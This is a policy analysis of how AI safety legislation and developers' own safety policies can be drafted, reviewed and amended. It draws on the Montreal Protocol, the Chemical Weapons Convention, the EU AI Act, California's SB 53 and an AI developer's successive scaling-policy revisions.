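*No developer may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until tests run by people have shown that it gives no serious help with biological weapons.*

| Words | Assumption | What would show it to be false | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more than 10^26 operations" | Smaller models are safe | A smaller model that helps novices | Probably within months of the first dangerous model |
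| "tests … have shown" | Tests can settle the question | A well-run trial with an unclear result | Already happened |
| "run by people" | Trials finish before the next model arrives | Developers releasing models faster than that | Already happened |
| "until", "release" | The danger starts at release | Theft or misuse of an unreleased model | At any time |
| "no serious help" | Everyone measures help against the same baseline | Two competent testers who disagree about it | At the first dispute |

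The word "shown" is the first part of the clause to fail. The trial with 153 novices could neither establish nor rule out that AI doubled their chance of success, and reliably detecting a doubling would take about 640 people. At 39 four-hour sessions each, that is roughly 100,000 hours of laboratory work for one model. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Testing all of them this way would take 29,000 to 95,000 people, none of whom could have much laboratory experience.

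In practice, the clause would therefore ban new models above the threshold. If a legislature wants such a ban, it should write and debate the clause explicitly as a ban.

The baseline that testers compare a new model with is easier to overlook. If it includes other AI models, each release makes the next one look less helpful. Anthropic addresses this in its threshold for novel weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also addresses it, excluding information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for broadly trained, general-purpose models.

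Any developer outside the law's reach would gain an advantage over those who obey it. Waiting for a trial with human participants could take longer than the few months that separate the leading American developers. The disadvantage to those who obey would be smaller if the clause covered every model offered to users in the country, as American exhaust limits covered imported cars.

### A redraft and what it costs

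A redraft could keep the aim and drop the demand for proof:

*(1) Before using a model widely or offering it to users in this country, a developer must run the tests on the regulator's list if training took more than 10^26 operations or if the regulator has named the model.*

*(2) Unless the tests rule out serious help with biological weapons, the developer must apply the listed safeguards against misuse and theft.*

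*(3) The developer may relax them if an independent assessor confirms, from a trial with human participants, that the model gives no serious help.*

*(4) "Serious help" means at least doubling a novice's chance of completing the listed laboratory tasks, compared with a novice who has no AI model.*

*(5) The regulator must review the figure and the lists every year, and within 60 days if a smaller model gives serious help, if the tests can no longer rule out danger in most new models, or if somebody reliably defeats a listed safeguard.*

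A developer can obey this rule on the day it takes effect, because quick tests and filters already exist. Developers don't have to complete the slow trial before release, but they can use it to earn relief from the rule's requirements.

The redraft is much less clear than the original. Anyone can understand the original sentence, but a developer reading the redraft has to consult two lists and cannot be sure what they will contain next year. The redraft is also less strict, because it lets a developer with ambiguous evidence release its model behind filters that may fail, which the original prohibited. Its definition of serious help also leaves a gap, since it excludes a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 9%.

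The redraft also shifts the burden between developers. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot keep filters on the copies people download, so it has to wait for a trial unless the quick tests clear its model. For that company, the redraft is nearly as strict as the original.

Repeating the test on the redraft shows a new weak point, the assumption that adequate safeguards exist. If somebody defeats all the safeguards, the developer can still obey by withholding the model, just as a U-boat commander could obey by letting a ship go. Withholding it would hurt the developer more or less depending on whether its rivals must do the same.

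### How long a change takes

Clause 5 works only if somebody can change the figure and the lists in time. The table shows how long such changes have taken, or would take, in four legal systems. The last column assumes the compute used for frontier models keeps growing fourfold a year.

| Change | Who must agree | Time | Growth in training compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the EU AI Act, 2025–26 | Parliament and the Council | 250 days from proposal to force | 2.6× |
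| Adjusting the Montreal Protocol, 1995–96 | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of two groups | About 14 months, including notice | 5× |
| Adding to the chemical weapons lists, 2018–20 | No objections, or a vote of the parties | 600 days | 10× |
| Changing the EU compute threshold | The Commission, if neither Parliament nor the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts | 1.4× to 2× |
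| Changing SB 53's definitions | California's legislature | About a year, at the speed of SB 53 itself | 4× |

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can change the amount and timing of cuts in chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. A proposal must circulate six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notification. The parties agreed on one set of changes in December 1995, and most of these took effect on 5 August 1996, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the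 Ozone Layer* (1996).

The parties have used this procedure at seven meetings. The original goal for the main group of chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was to halve consumption by the late 1990s. The parties adjusted this twice, ending with a complete phase-out by 1996 for richer countries. The phase-out exempts uses the parties agree are essential, which for some years included asthma inhalers. The procedure partly explains the faster phase-out, but manufacturers were also finding substitutes, so the parties were tightening duties that had become easier to meet.

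Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed to an amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons, which took effect in 2019. The United States ratified it in 2022.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes the same kind of distinction in *Article XV Amendments*. An amendment to the main text fails if a single party votes against it. Technical changes to the annexes, which include the lists of chemicals for inspection, pass automatically if the treaty's Executive Council recommends them and no party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide at their next session.

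In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals on 16 October 2018, and the Council recommended this on 14 January 2019. The text of the decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), records that one party then objected. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* identifies that party as Russia, which changed its position once the others accepted its proposal for further chemicals. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020 (Costanzi Research). Without the objection, they could have taken effect about eight months earlier.

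This was the first change to the lists since the treaty came into force in 1997. The delay did limited harm because the treaty bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, as the Arms Control Association points out. An AI rule can copy this by putting a general duty in the main text and the tests and safeguards that inspectors check in an adjustable list.

### A quick procedure that nobody uses

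Since August 2024, the European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* (2026), Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The threshold had not changed by September.

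Meanwhile the EU amended the Act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July. Amending the Act is the slower procedure, but it finished first because the duties for high-risk systems were about to apply and companies were not ready for them. The decision about the threshold has no comparable deadline.

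A deadline can also produce a hasty fix. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mostly gave itself more time.

California's legislature, by contrast, kept this power for itself. Committee amendments to the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California State Assembly. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general similar power, but the final law lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). In its recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

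Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric a threshold is based on, as well as updating the threshold's value. This matters more for AI than it did for most ozone-depleting chemicals, because a ton of a given chemical did the same damage every year. A regulator that can only raise or lower a compute threshold cannot do much once compute is no longer a good indicator of danger.

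### Sunset clauses and promised reviews

A sunset clause makes legislators review a rule by ending it unless they renew it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends sunset and review clauses to keep obsolete regulations from surviving through inertia. But inertia can also let a useful rule expire. The five-year balloon declaration of 1899 came up for renewal just as aircraft were improving. In the United States, security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

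The EU's delegation of power to the Commission has the opposite default, renewing automatically after five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, though either can revoke it at any time. This is usually the better default for a safety rule, because the protection stays in place when a legislature is too busy or divided to act. The drawback is that an infeasible duty also stays in place.

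A scheduled review avoids a sudden cutoff, but somebody has to carry it out. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 but did not change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter after a lawsuit and a court order. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's expert panels have assessed the science and the available substitutes about every four years since 1989, and the parties must base their adjustments on those assessments.

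McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, found few American health, safety and environmental programmes that both gather new evidence and revise their rules in response. Writers on AI now recommend similar arrangements. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends linking reviews to risk and capability thresholds, and Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, give their highest score to review processes triggered by specific technological advances. But their scores measure what a policy provides on paper, and a good written review clause was not enough for the lead standard.

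California's first review of SB 53's definitions will be an early test. The department must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists each due date beside a space for the filing date, so anyone can see whether the department is late. The legislature has no duty to respond, but a review clause could require a vote or a written answer within a set time.

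### When the bound party can amend the rule

Amending rules quickly creates the opposite danger, that a party can escape a duty by rewriting it. Anthropic issued five versions of its RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The four that followed version 3.0 came 27 to 43 days apart.

| Version | Days since the last | Stricter | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 286 | Risk Reports and published goals | No unconditional duty to pause |
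| 3.1 | 37 | None | The research threshold covers faster AI progress, not merely more productive researchers |
| 3.2 | 27 | The trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3 | 27 | Unclear | Unclear; new wording for the novel weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 43 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | A narrower research threshold; fewer staff must receive full reports; reports may be up to 30 days out of date; each outside reviewer may see only part |

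Some of the changes tighten the rules and others loosen them, and most are small. Anthropic had already met the new duty on redactions in its previous report, so that change required no new work. The change to the research threshold matters most, because Anthropic narrowed it twice in just over four months while its models were approaching it. In July the company said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and that steady progress would not count even if AI was preventing a slowdown. Version 3.0 had already removed the automatic pause, so Anthropic did not need to narrow the threshold to avoid one.

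The May 2025 change, which removed more kinds of insider from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, is harder to judge. Anthropic made it on 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. This did not depend on any discovery made that month, so Anthropic could have made the same argument when it revised the policy in March or the previous October.

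The timing may be innocent, since people read a rule most closely just before they have to follow it. The company may also have changed the standard because it could not meet it. An outsider cannot tell which is true, because the amendment removed the evidence that a late or failed attempt would have left.

Some parts of a policy need to change quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A drafter can let the developer update its tests freely while making it much harder to change which attackers the safeguards must stop.

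### Protections against convenient amendments

| Rule | Notice | Published reasons | Approval | Limit on loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Six months before the meeting, usually six after notification | Expert assessments | The other parties | A special majority, for one cut in the 1987 text |
| Chemical weapons lists | 90 days to object, usually 180 before taking effect | Evaluation sent to all parties | The other parties | The general ban remains |
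| EU delegated acts | Three to six months | Yes | Parliament or the Council can block | Only for some duties |
| SB 53 frameworks | None; publication within 30 days after a change | Yes | None required | None |
| Anthropic's RSP | None required; publication by the effective date | Change log | Its own board, after consulting the trust | None for the policy itself |

Advance notice of a rule change gives outsiders time to object, but it also delays repairs. When changes to American limits on computer exports had to wait 180 days for Congress, the new limits were partly out of date before they took effect. Publishing the reasons for a change causes less delay. Published reasons do not stop a bad change, but they can embarrass a company whose reasons are weak, and they let readers notice when an argument was available months earlier. SB 53's publication duty may not cover the RSP, since Anthropic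 says it addresses that law's requirements in separate documents.

Outside approval is the strongest of these protections and the slowest. If the approver has to examine every edit, there will soon be more edits than the available people can review, as with code review. The drafter can require approval only for changes that weaken a duty, and let the developer strengthen its safeguards without asking anyone.

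The original ozone treaty made its limits harder to loosen than to leave in place. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the 50% cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A new provision of the EU AI Act, quoted in *AI Act Documents*, instead lets the Commission limit some high-risk duties for products that already have their own safety laws, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

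None of the five arrangements prevents a party from weakening a duty that is just about to apply to it. A clause could do so:

*A change that weakens a duty does not apply to any model that has already triggered the duty, or that the developer releases within 90 days of the change, unless an independent assessor confirms that nobody could meet the duty as written.*

The exception matters because the drafter may have made a mistake. Anthropic's old requirement to test every three months led to rushed tests, and a strict lock would have kept it in force for the models that most needed careful testing. Even with the exception, the assessor could not have helped, because testing every three months was possible, even though it was counterproductive. A drafter could widen the exception to cover duties that reduce safety, but this would give developers another argument for being excused.

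If Anthropic's policy had contained this clause in May 2025, the company would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against the insiders it had just excluded, hold the model back for about three months, or convince an outsider that nobody could meet the standard. Whichever it chose, the public would have learned something about whether the original duty was feasible.
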